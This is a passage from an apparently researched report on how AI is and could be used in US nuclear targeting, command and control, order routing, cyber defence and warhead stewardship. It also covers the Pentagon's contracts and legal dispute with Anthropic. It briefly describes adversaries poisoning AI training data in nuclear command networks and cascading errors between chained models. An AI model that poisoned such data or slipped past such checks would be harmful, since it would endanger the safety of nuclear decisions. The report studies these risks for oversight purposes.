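This still helps a lot, because nobody could look carefully at a million vehicles. If each flagged image takes two minutes to check, one analyst could finish in about 35 hours. If the analysts correctly reject 99% of the false flags and keep 95% of the real ones, they would confirm about 43 launchers and mistake about 10 other vehicles for launchers, so roughly a fifth of the entries would be wrong.

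In a crisis, analysts might have to work faster. If they rejected only 95% of the false flags, they would confirm about 50 vehicles that were not launchers, and more than half of the entries would be wrong, even though the software was as accurate as before. These numbers are invented, and real analysts would use other intelligence too, but the example shows why the time available for checking matters as much as the software's accuracy.

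An analyst then enters one of the 53 vehicles as a possible target. The entry might record the vehicle's coordinates, the missile type and the analyst's confidence, but not that software flagged the image first. Because a person selected the target, even Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI target selection might not apply.

From this point on, most of the process involves checking the weapon rather than the target. The four terms in the damage expectancy do not include the chance that a vehicle identified as a launcher is really a crane. A planner could calculate the same 80% chance that a warhead will destroy the vehicle whether it is a missile launcher or a good decoy.

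The formula also doesn't account for whether the launcher has moved. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by then, somewhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If the launcher had a 50% chance of staying put, an 80% damage expectancy would mean a 40% chance of destroying it.

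The planner therefore needs to track the launcher continuously or predict where it will go. A model might learn that launchers from one base usually return to the same tunnel before dawn, and the planner could aim at the tunnel. But the model would have learned that pattern from peacetime exercises, and a crew that expects an attack has good reason to act differently. The prediction would therefore be least reliable in a crisis, when the planner would need it.

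### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the best-known US military tool of this general kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes the current system as AI-based software that the Army uses to analyse satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data. As of December 2025, Palantir owned the software and licensed it to the Army. Toh argues that this arrangement discourages the military from learning to do such analysis itself and from understanding the risks.

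Other commands use Maven for more routine work. TRANSCOM adopted it in 2025 to get a better picture of the areas where it provides transport, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). Its commander, Reed, told DefenseScoop that he had pushed for Maven's adoption and wanted to use it more widely (*New Transcom commander embraces digital tools amid global challenges*, 2025).

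TRANSCOM uses Maven and sends AI-generated options to STRATCOM, so Maven may already contribute to STRATCOM's planning. This is an inference, because neither commander named Maven when they discussed those options in 2026. Any such contribution would be to logistics. Establishing a link to nuclear targeting would require further evidence, such as a record that an object first detected by Maven had become an entry in the National Target Base. Toh's account covers surveillance and targeting in general and does not connect Maven to nuclear targeting.

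### How conventional AI could enter nuclear plans

The 2024 guidance required the military to integrate non-nuclear capabilities into nuclear planning. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that he would continue revising STRATCOM's plans along these lines and work with the regional commands on contingency plans involving nuclear weapons. He also wanted conventional hypersonic missiles, which could hit distant and urgent targets without using a nuclear weapon.

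A 2018 U.S. Air Force budget paper, *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network*, describes a planning system, now part of SMPES, that develops both nuclear and conventional attack options. Planners could therefore use the same program to compare a nuclear strike on a missile base with a conventional one.

Suppose a regional command uses an AI tool to locate air-defence radars. Its planners schedule conventional missiles to destroy one of them ten minutes before a bomber with a nuclear weapon flies past. If the tool has mistaken a decoy for the radar, the real radar will survive and may help shoot down the bomber. An AI error could then make the plan fail, even though no AI selected a nuclear target or was used in the nuclear part of the plan.

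An error could also reach the nuclear part of the plan through the kind of indirect influence that worries Shanahan. STRATCOM staff who would never approve an untested model for nuclear targeting might accept its list of suspected launchers if the list arrived as ordinary intelligence from another command.

The documents show that the commands plan jointly and share software, but they don't directly show AI-generated targets passing from conventional tools into nuclear plans. That is a fairly strong inference, because integration would achieve little if the commands could not share intelligence about targets. Such transfers would be easy to trace if each target entry carried a permanent record of any model that helped produce it.

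### Would AI make the plans better?

Supporters of AI can point out that planners working without it have a poor record of restraint. The first unified US nuclear war plan, from 1962, targeted at least 130 cities, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that carrying it out would kill hundreds of millions of people in the Soviet Union and China. Rivalry between the Air Force and Navy helped shape the target lists. Better software could catch duplicate targets, outdated coordinates and missing data that tired planners overlook.

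AI could also give a president smaller options. If a crisis involved one missile base, planners might have time to prepare a strike on that base alone instead of offering a larger preplanned option. They could compare a nuclear strike with a conventional one and look for the lowest yield that would work. This is probably the best argument for AI in planning, because a president with only large options might choose one for lack of an alternative.

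The argument about civilians is weaker. US policy forbids intentionally targeting civilians, and papers published by Hayes (2026) in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* show that STRATCOM's lawyers have long considered how the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear targeting. A model that predicted fallout quickly could help planners comply, perhaps by choosing a different height of burst. But many military targets are in or near cities, and no choice of aim point would do much to protect civilians around a command post in the middle of a capital. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that a counterforce strategy would still kill millions of civilians.

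Smaller options also carry risks. A president might be more willing to order a strike that software predicts will kill 2,000 people than one that would kill 200,000. If the prediction is wrong, or the adversary responds with a much larger attack, the smaller option will have made things worse. Air Force doctrine calls controlling escalation perhaps the planner's most difficult task, since an adversary may see an attack meant to show restraint as the start of a larger one. A model would have almost no real data on nuclear escalation to learn from.

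Good plans also hold back some attacks deliberately. Under 1974 guidance, planners were to withhold some attacks on the enemy's highest command, and on the sensors its leaders would need to understand what the United States was doing, so that someone would still be able to end the war. A program that ranked targets by military value would probably put that command near the top. An engineer could write the exception into an optimiser as a rule, and a planner could check that the optimiser had followed it. A model trained on old plans might learn to omit the command without learning the reason, then include it when circumstances changed.

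Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. If STRATCOM uses software to produce 50 new options in the time one used to take, it needs many more reviewers or a much quicker review. It could instead produce only a few options and spend the time saved checking them. Correll and Reed have emphasised how much faster AI makes their planning, but did not say in the interview how much of the saved time goes to review.

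## Does AI help leaders decide and pass on orders?

No public document shows that AI helps a president decide on a nuclear strike or carries the order to the forces. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, said the command was developing AI tools to support leaders' decisions, but he did not name the tools. Other officers want AI to route messages through damaged networks. This use is less controversial, although a routing fault could stop a valid order from arriving.

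### Where the minutes go

AI can speed up a nuclear decision only if it shortens the steps that take the most time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, by former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2019), gives a timetable for a Russian missile attack in which the president launches before the warheads arrive. The first two columns of this table follow that timetable, and the other two suggest where AI might fit.

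| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI might add | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Satellites detect the missiles, and warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Faster sorting of real and false tracks | High confidence in a false track |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach | A draft briefing, ready when people join | A missing caveat |
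| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander describes the threat and the options, and recommends one | A clearer picture of the attack | Casualty estimates that look more precise than they are |
| 10–17 | Radars confirm the attack by minute 15, while the president deliberates | New options, or a comparison of existing ones | A good option left off the list |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity | Almost nothing | A weaker identity check |
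| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and sends the order | Working routes through a damaged network | A blocked or altered order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes and prepare the missiles | Almost nothing | A false order that passes the check |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles launch | Nothing | Nobody can recall them |

The first Russian warheads would explode between minutes 27 and 30.

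The president has about seven minutes to deliberate in this scenario. If AI halved both the three-minute initial assessment and the one-minute briefing, the president would have about nine minutes, a worthwhile gain. But the radars would still not detect the missiles until about minute 10, so the two extra minutes would come before a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. The extra time would help if the president used it to ask questions rather than to decide sooner.

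Notifying the president and connecting the advisers takes five minutes, the longest step before the briefing. AI could do little to shorten it, but a more reliable conference system might help. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in real events as well as exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may also want to consult allies, which would use up more of the seven minutes.

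An attack from submarines near the United States would leave even less time, because their missiles could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Blair's timetable has about five minutes between the president's order and the first launch, so the president would have to give the order by minute 10, just as the briefing ended, to launch anything before the warheads arrived. Saving two minutes would give the president two minutes to think.

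This deadline comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations. In Blair's scenario, US submarines do not start launching until minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and bombers attack hours later. A president willing to risk losing the silos could wait for much better information, as long as the command system survived. Waiting also avoids launching on a false alarm, and NTI, a nuclear security organisation, points out that a president can't take back a launch order.

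Congress required a study of how to give presidents more time to decide. The resulting paper, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), recommends preparing advisers and forces better and making communications more likely to survive an attack. Both would reduce the pressure to launch quickly, and neither needs AI. The paper opposes giving up the ability to launch quickly, arguing that it strengthens deterrence and keeps options open in extreme circumstances.

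They also think the usual step-by-step picture is misleading. Leaders could spend much of a crisis going back and forth between working out what was happening and developing options. This might go on for hours or days, and the president might never order a launch.

AI could help more in a slow crisis like this. Chambers and colleagues want the government to notice earlier when an adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, watch teams followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, but this practice has since weakened. A model that had learned the routine might detect a departure from it, and an hour's warning before a launch would help leaders far more than saving two minutes in a briefing.

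A false signal could lead the United States to prepare its own forces, which the adversary might see as a threat. An adversary could also tamper with the model in advance. Hays describes a first-strike scenario in which months of cyberattacks come before a crisis in Europe. The attackers map weaknesses in NC3 and try to poison AI training data.

### What commanders say they want

The best evidence that STRATCOM is working on AI to support decisions is Cotton's (2024) speech to military intelligence and IT staff in Omaha, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. Cotton said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for "complex, time-sensitive scenarios", but did not name a product, a supplier or a delivery date.

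The speech also suggests these tools were some way off. STRATCOM struggled to use its own data because of incompatible formats, manual data entry and slow approval of new software. It would have to centralise the data before it could add AI to NC3, and had "a long way to go", according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). A program that summarised the state of US forces would be little use in a crisis if staff still had to enter each bomber's status by hand.

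Cotton asked for research on the "cascading effects of AI models" and on the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making, which is the risk that worries Shanahan. In a cascade, one model's summary might omit a damaged radar, a second model might build options from that summary, and a third might estimate the casualties from those options. The president would see only the casualty estimates, and the officer presenting them might not know about the radar either.

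In November 2024 Cotton gave a more concrete example, which TWZ quotes. If the president asked for a particular kind of strike, Cotton wanted to return with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours". AI could help by processing intelligence and tracking the forces. Cotton also promised that STRATCOM would never have a "WOPR", the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

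Reducing hours to minutes would help a lot in a slow crisis but less in Blair's scenario, partly because a new option would also have to reach the crews. Blair describes the launch order as half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen option, and codes that unlock the weapons and prove the order is genuine. A message that short can select a plan the crews already have, but it probably couldn't describe a new one. STRATCOM would have to send the new targeting data first and check that it had arrived, which could use up much of the time AI had saved.

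Air Force and Space Force officials described other uses at a symposium in March 2025. According to TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message. Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and identify cybersecurity trends. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. None of them named a tool in the remarks that TWZ quotes.

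Admiral Correll went further in March 2026, telling Congress in testimony that AI is "integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". This is good evidence that the command values AI highly, but weak evidence that AI helps with nuclear decisions, because the phrase could refer to the route and equipment planning for which Correll says STRATCOM already uses AI.

In August 2026 Admiral Correll also warned that AI, cyber operations and social media extend a war's effects far beyond the battlefield, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). This matters for decision support because a program summarising news during a crisis could pass a fake video of an explosion to the president's advisers.

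Officials and researchers also discuss these ideas at STRATCOM's deterrence symposium. IGCC's *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium* reports that speakers said AI was already changing logistics and decision-making, but some participants worried that poor training data could lead to escalation. Researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology went to the 2026 symposium to discuss their findings on AI in NC3, according to *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026). These discussions show that people are interested in such tools, but they aren't evidence that a working one exists. There also seems to be no public account of AI in Global Thunder, STRATCOM's yearly nuclear command exercise, and no published contract for an AI tool for the president's conference.

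### Summaries, options and recommendations

The Pentagon approved the main requirements for a decision-support tool in early 2018, and by June 2019 the Air Force was leading its development, according to Chambers and colleagues. The tool was supposed to improve how the president is told about an attack. In the most urgent cases, they explain, the president would probably learn of one by voice or video conference, without visual aids like the computer models presidents see before a hurricane. Ordinary software can draw a map of incoming missiles, so the project may not have needed AI. Cotton's tools could be a later version of it, but no public evidence connects them.

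AI would be more useful for summarising a confusing situation. Suppose the warning teams report medium confidence, one radar is out of service, the attack looks oddly small, and STRATCOM's commander has one minute to explain this. A language model could draft a briefing in seconds, in plainer language than officers tend to use. Chambers and colleagues want conferences to put military advice into the language of an elected official.

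But a summary has to leave things out. If the model omitted the broken radar, the president would not know to ask about it. The commander might not have time to catch the omission by comparing the draft with the original reports. Engineers could partly solve this by using set rules to fill in some items, such as the confidence level and the status of each sensor, and letting the model write only the rest.

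AI could also give a president more options. Hays suggests that it might work like a war game run in near real time, simulating an adversary's reactions and finding options that planners had missed.

However, the same software could also narrow the choice. If it ranked 20 options and displayed only the top three, it would in effect reject the other 17. It might also omit the option of waiting, because waiting has no target or damage expectancy to score. Chambers and colleagues say that the conference should not pressure a president to decide, so any list of options ought to include waiting and show what information is likely to arrive in the next few minutes.

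A program that recommended an option would go further. No US official appears to have publicly asked for AI that advises a president to use nuclear weapons. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points, and that most analysts want to keep it in a supporting role. But the commander of STRATCOM already gives the president a recommendation. If the commander's staff used AI to compare the options, the AI could influence that recommendation without the president seeing its output.

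AI would perhaps be most useful after the first explosions. Hays thinks it could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate quickly which US forces had survived. Chambers and colleagues also recommend better assessment after an attack. A president who trusted STRATCOM to identify the surviving forces and communicate with them would have less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. The main difficulty is that the model would have to work with damaged sensors in a situation nobody has observed.

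### Getting an order through a damaged network

Neuman argues that AI would help with communications because signals will go "in 100 different directions", some over compromised links, and an operator won't be able to tell which route is safest. Nuclear explosions would make the choice harder by disturbing radio signals. Hays suggests that AI could detect a jammed or broken link and route messages around it faster than people could.

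People object less to using AI to route orders because it doesn't influence whether a president orders an attack. Routing is also easier to test than advice about nuclear war, for which engineers have no comparable test. The message that arrives should be identical to the one that was sent, so they can run millions of ordinary messages through the software and count the failures. The software also doesn't need to read the order, so the order can stay encrypted.

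Still, AI could make delivery less reliable if engineers used it in the wrong way. The military sends an emergency action message by several routes at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are four independent routes and each has a 70% chance of delivering the order. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.3⁴ = 99.2%

A program that sent the order by a single route would do worse, even if it found one with a 95% chance of success. Using AI to improve all four routes would be better. If it raised each route's chance to 80%, the chance that at least one worked would be about 99.8%. But if the program also had a 1% chance of failing in a way that blocked all four routes, the overall chance would fall to 98.8%, slightly worse than without AI.

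In this example, the program would be worth using only if it blocked all the routes in fewer than about one in 150 attempts. Engineers could avoid most of the problem by keeping at least one route, such as the very low frequency signal to submarines, outside the program's control.

Forging an order would be harder than blocking one. According to Hays, the crews' codes are time-sensitive and come in sealed packages, and two people must confirm the order independently. Routing software without access to valid codes could not write an order that passed this check. AI that helped prepare the message would be more dangerous, because it would handle valid codes. If the AI entered the wrong option in an authenticated order, the crews would have no obvious way to notice.

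People can make similar mistakes. Blair knew of a case in which STRATCOM retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. The crews' codes should stop such a message from causing a launch, but software that forwarded messages automatically could spread the same mistake much faster. Launch orders are so short that there is little reason to let AI write them.

Neuman wants a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data "is exactly right". That is a sensible division of labour, since a person can compare a short message with the original but cannot evaluate a hundred routes. However, checking the message does not protect against a bad route, because an adversary who controlled a link could delay an order, or notice that one was on its way, even without being able to read it.

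### Spotting intruders and managing the spectrum

As the military replaces analog equipment with digital networks, intruders gain more ways in. An AI monitor could learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Hays reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is developing autonomous cyber-defence agents for critical military networks. This is evidence of research on military networks in general, but not of such an agent in NC3.

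Traffic on a nuclear command network would be far from normal in a real crisis. Staff would turn on backup terminals, message volumes would rise, and aircraft might take over from ground stations. A monitor trained on peacetime traffic could misclassify these changes as an intrusion. An officer could ignore a false alert, but a monitor that could disconnect terminals might cut off a launch crew just as an order was on its way.

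Requiring an officer to approve every response is also risky, because an automated attack could spread faster than the officer could react. A reasonable compromise would be to let the software isolate maintenance and office networks on its own, but require a person's approval to cut any link that carries nuclear orders.

The case for managing radio frequencies with AI is similar. Software could move a signal to another frequency as soon as someone jammed the first, and a mistake might temporarily block a message. Cotton called the electromagnetic spectrum "a critical maneuver space" and pointed to a STRATCOM spectrum operations centre established in 2023, but did not connect the centre with AI, so the speech is not evidence that STRATCOM plans to use AI there.

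### How far these uses have gone

The public evidence supports the following adoption levels. Classified work could put any of these uses higher.

| Use | Adoption level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries for leaders | Research | Cotton said in 2024 that decision-support tools were in development |
| Generating nuclear options | Stated aim | Cotton wanted to offer the president options in minutes |
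| Generating logistics options | Daily use | Correll and General Reed described this in 2026 |
| Recommending a nuclear option to the president | None documented | No official appears to have asked for it |
| Routing nuclear orders | Stated aim | Neuman described it as a future use |
| Cyber defence of NC3 | Stated aim | Rose suggested looking for trends; DARPA's research covers military networks more generally |
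| Managing the spectrum for NC3 | None documented | Cotton discussed the spectrum without linking it to AI |

### New command aircraft

More AI may enter NC3 as the military replaces old equipment. General Stephen Davis, who leads Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators that the systems the president relies on still have a Cold War-era architecture (Davis, 2026, in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). He listed the E-4C, which will replace the E-4B command post, among the new systems that need funding.

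The Navy plans to replace the E-6B with the E-130J for relaying orders to submarines. The E-6B's other job, known as Looking Glass, is to direct nuclear forces from the air if an attack destroys STRATCOM's headquarters. The Air Force is planning a separate aircraft for that job. There appears to be no public evidence of AI in any of these three aircraft.

Airborne command posts would be a difficult place to use AI. Cotton said in 2024 that STRATCOM was investing in secure cloud computing for critical applications. That may work well at a headquarters, but these aircraft are meant for when ground stations and networks may no longer exist. An AI tool would have to run on the aircraft's own computers, probably with old or incomplete data, and the crew would need to be able to do the job without it.

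The gradual replacement of NC3 offers a way to test new tools. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Chris Adams of Northrop Grumman compares the process to grabbing the next ring on a playground before letting go of the last. If the military ran old and new equipment side by side, engineers could compare an AI tool's output with that of the system it would replace. This would work well for daily tasks such as routing test messages, but less well for decision support, because there would be no real nuclear crisis in which to compare the two.

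## What do AI models do in the weapons laboratories and in daily nuclear work?

According to public sources, the weapons laboratories have gone further in adopting AI than any other part of the US nuclear deterrent. Their scientists gained access to an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer in August 2025, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) uses AI to study how warheads age. Commercial language models also run on the Pentagon's classified networks. No public source seems to report that these models are used within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but their output could still inform nuclear decisions through ordinary staff work.

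### Keeping warheads reliable without testing them

The United States last conducted an explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, scientists have had to judge in other ways whether ageing warheads would still work, a task known as stockpile stewardship. They take apart sample warheads, inspect the parts, run laboratory experiments and compare the results with computer simulations and data from old tests. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive parts, and Sandia develops most of the other parts. Every year the three laboratory directors and the commander of STRATCOM assess the stockpile and advise whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

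Machine learning can speed up the simulations. Suppose one detailed run takes 10 hours, and an engineer wants to know how 10,000 combinations of small defects would affect a warhead. Running them all would take 100,000 hours of computer time. The engineer could instead run 500, train a model on the results and use it to predict the other 9,500 in seconds. Running the 100 most worrying cases in full would bring the total to 6,000 hours, 94% less.

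Such a model, known as a surrogate, is reliable only for cases similar to those it learned from. A warhead's first stage must release enough energy to set off the second, so performance can drop abruptly once a defect passes some threshold. If none of the 500 runs came close to that threshold, the surrogate might miss the drop, and the 100 cases the engineer checked would then not include the dangerous one.

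Ageing plutonium raises a similar problem. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and the United States stopped making warhead cores in quantity in 1989, so most cores are more than 35 years old. A model can learn how the metal changes from samples of that age, but there is no century-old core to check its predictions against. The best checks available are experiments, such as those in Nevada where scientists use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

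Inspection suits machine learning better because people can check most of the answers. A program can compare an X-ray of a new part with images of thousands of good ones and flag a possible crack. Serious defects are rare, so the program would have few real examples to learn from. However, an inspector who was unsure could measure the part again or cut it open.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes how NNSA uses AI to simulate warheads, for example by building "digital twins" (computer copies) of existing weapons to study how they age and perform. NNSA also uses AI to speed up weapons development. The memo rates AI models of warhead ageing as less risky than AI in NC3 because the work stays largely inside the Energy Department, although a poorly secured model could leak technical data about weapons.

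That ranking seems right, mainly because scientists have more time to catch a mistake. If a surrogate model wrongly predicts that a part will last another ten years, they have years of inspections in which to notice, whereas an officer who receives a false missile warning has only minutes. But a mistake about ageing could affect every warhead of one type at once, and the United States might not discover it until it needed the weapons.

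### What the laboratories run

The best-documented system is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. By August 28, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on that network for researchers at all three weapons laboratories to share, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

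The laboratory also said that scientists regularly used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications" across the national laboratories. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of NNSA, listed three uses of AI: analysing diagnostic data, optimising the design of experiments and improving how facilities run. These statements are good evidence of daily use, but they come from a press release issued with a commercial partner, which includes no error rates or examples of a weapons problem that o3 solved. The hundreds of applications also include scientific work unrelated to weapons.

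By December 2026, o3 is an old model, and there appears to be no public confirmation of which model Venado runs now. There also appears to be no public confirmation of whether scientists have used an AI model to change a warhead's design. Los Alamos planned another AI machine for 2026, but for basic science.

Sharing one model could weaken the reviews that Los Alamos and Livermore do of each other's weapons work, a risk the announcement does not discuss. These reviews are valuable partly because the two laboratories use different people and computer codes. If scientists at both used the same model to analyse the data or write the code, they could make the same mistake and then agree with each other. A similar problem arises when two missile sensors feed one fusion model. The laboratories could reduce the risk by having the reviewers use a different model, or none.

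NNSA also used Anthropic's Claude models in at least some of the work it funded. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that involved Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The orders, which became public through a lawsuit, do not show whether any of this work concerned warheads. It is unclear whether NNSA has since let the work resume.

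### Missile, bomber and submarine units

There is less public evidence about the units that operate the weapons. The clearest case is STRATCOM, which already uses AI for route and equipment planning, as Admiral Correll described in 2026. But this is daily use at a headquarters, and it does not show what AI tools missile crews or submarine engineers have.

The Air Force's PANDA program (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant) predicts when aircraft parts will fail. Programs like this compare sensor readings and repair records from many aircraft, then flag a part when its data resemble those of other parts shortly before they failed. Mechanics can then replace the part during planned maintenance instead of after a breakdown.

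Success with one kind of aircraft might not carry over to nuclear forces. Transport planes fly often and produce a lot of data. The Air Force has far fewer B-52s, and a Minuteman III missile spends years in its silo without flying, so a model would have few failures to learn from. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so a model would have to run on board or receive the data after the boat returned to port.

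Maintenance predictions could eventually affect war plans, because planners use a weapon's reliability to calculate damage expectancy. If a model overestimated the missiles' reliability and its figures entered that calculation, planners might assign too few weapons to a target. Testing real missiles would guard against this, and the Air Force already test-fires unarmed Minuteman IIIs from California.

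Machine learning could plausibly help with base security too. The missile silos are spread across thousands of square miles of farmland and prairie, and guards may have to drive a long way to find that an animal set off an alarm. With image recognition, they could find out sooner. There seem to be no published results for such a system at a US missile field.

### Commercial models on military networks

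On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The contract papers became public after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

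Most Pentagon staff are more likely to use these models through GenAI.mil, a service for unclassified work that began in December 2025. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official who uses the service complained that it could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon was apparently trying to change this, since its GenAI.mil team had taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build AI agents in July 2026. That fleet includes ballistic missile submarines, but there is no evidence that their crews attended.

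Classified networks have a separate set of models. In February 2026, Claude was one of the few available there, through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software. On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). TechSpot lists eight: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI, the maker of Grok) and a newer firm, Reflection AI.

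Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models by September 10. All the work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Michael expected to finish by the end of September and said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. President Trump's June memorandum had already given the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers, as Basumallik and colleagues note.

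Clearance for a classified network means roughly that officials trust the software and its supplier with secrets of a certain level. It does not authorize use in nuclear command, and a secure model can still misread a radar track. None of these accounts places a commercial model inside NC3. The Federation of American Scientists memo comes closest, stating that "simpler forms of AI" already work in early-warning sensors, but it names no system, and that phrase hardly describes a large language model. The speed of the move away from Claude also suggests that the models were not deeply embedded in nuclear command, where replacing a component normally takes years.

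### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute grew out of talks in fall 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo required every Pentagon AI contract to include an "any lawful use" term.

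Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Much of the dispute was therefore about who should have the authority to rule out military uses, more than about any planned operation.

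According to Albergotti, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during the talks in early December 2025 whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile and puts the meeting in January. Officials claimed that Amodei had in effect told the Pentagon to call the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence.

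Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration, which dates the meeting to December 4 and describes a requirement to call Anthropic for an exception to one of its bans. No published transcript shows what Amodei said. The scenario involved shooting down an incoming missile, not launching an American one, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon wanted Claude for nuclear command. A large language model would also be an odd choice for guiding an interceptor, which needs fast and predictable software.

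When reporters asked about nuclear weapons that week, a senior defense official said that the policy remained "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ" them and that nobody was considering giving that decision to AI. This was firmer than STRATCOM's assurance the following month that AI "will not replace" human decision-making, but neither statement covers the actions that inform the decision.

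Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

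Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's decision did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, although Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

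The Pentagon won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority held, 2–1, that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

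The two rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes, and Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon. After the August ruling, Michael insisted that the company "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

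### What the contracts allow in nuclear work

Neither of Anthropic's two bans mentions nuclear weapons. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably have covered a Claude model that launched a missile on its own, but not one that summarised satellite warnings for the president or compared war plans. So even if Anthropic had won the argument, its contract would have allowed most of the uses that worry critics of AI in NC3.

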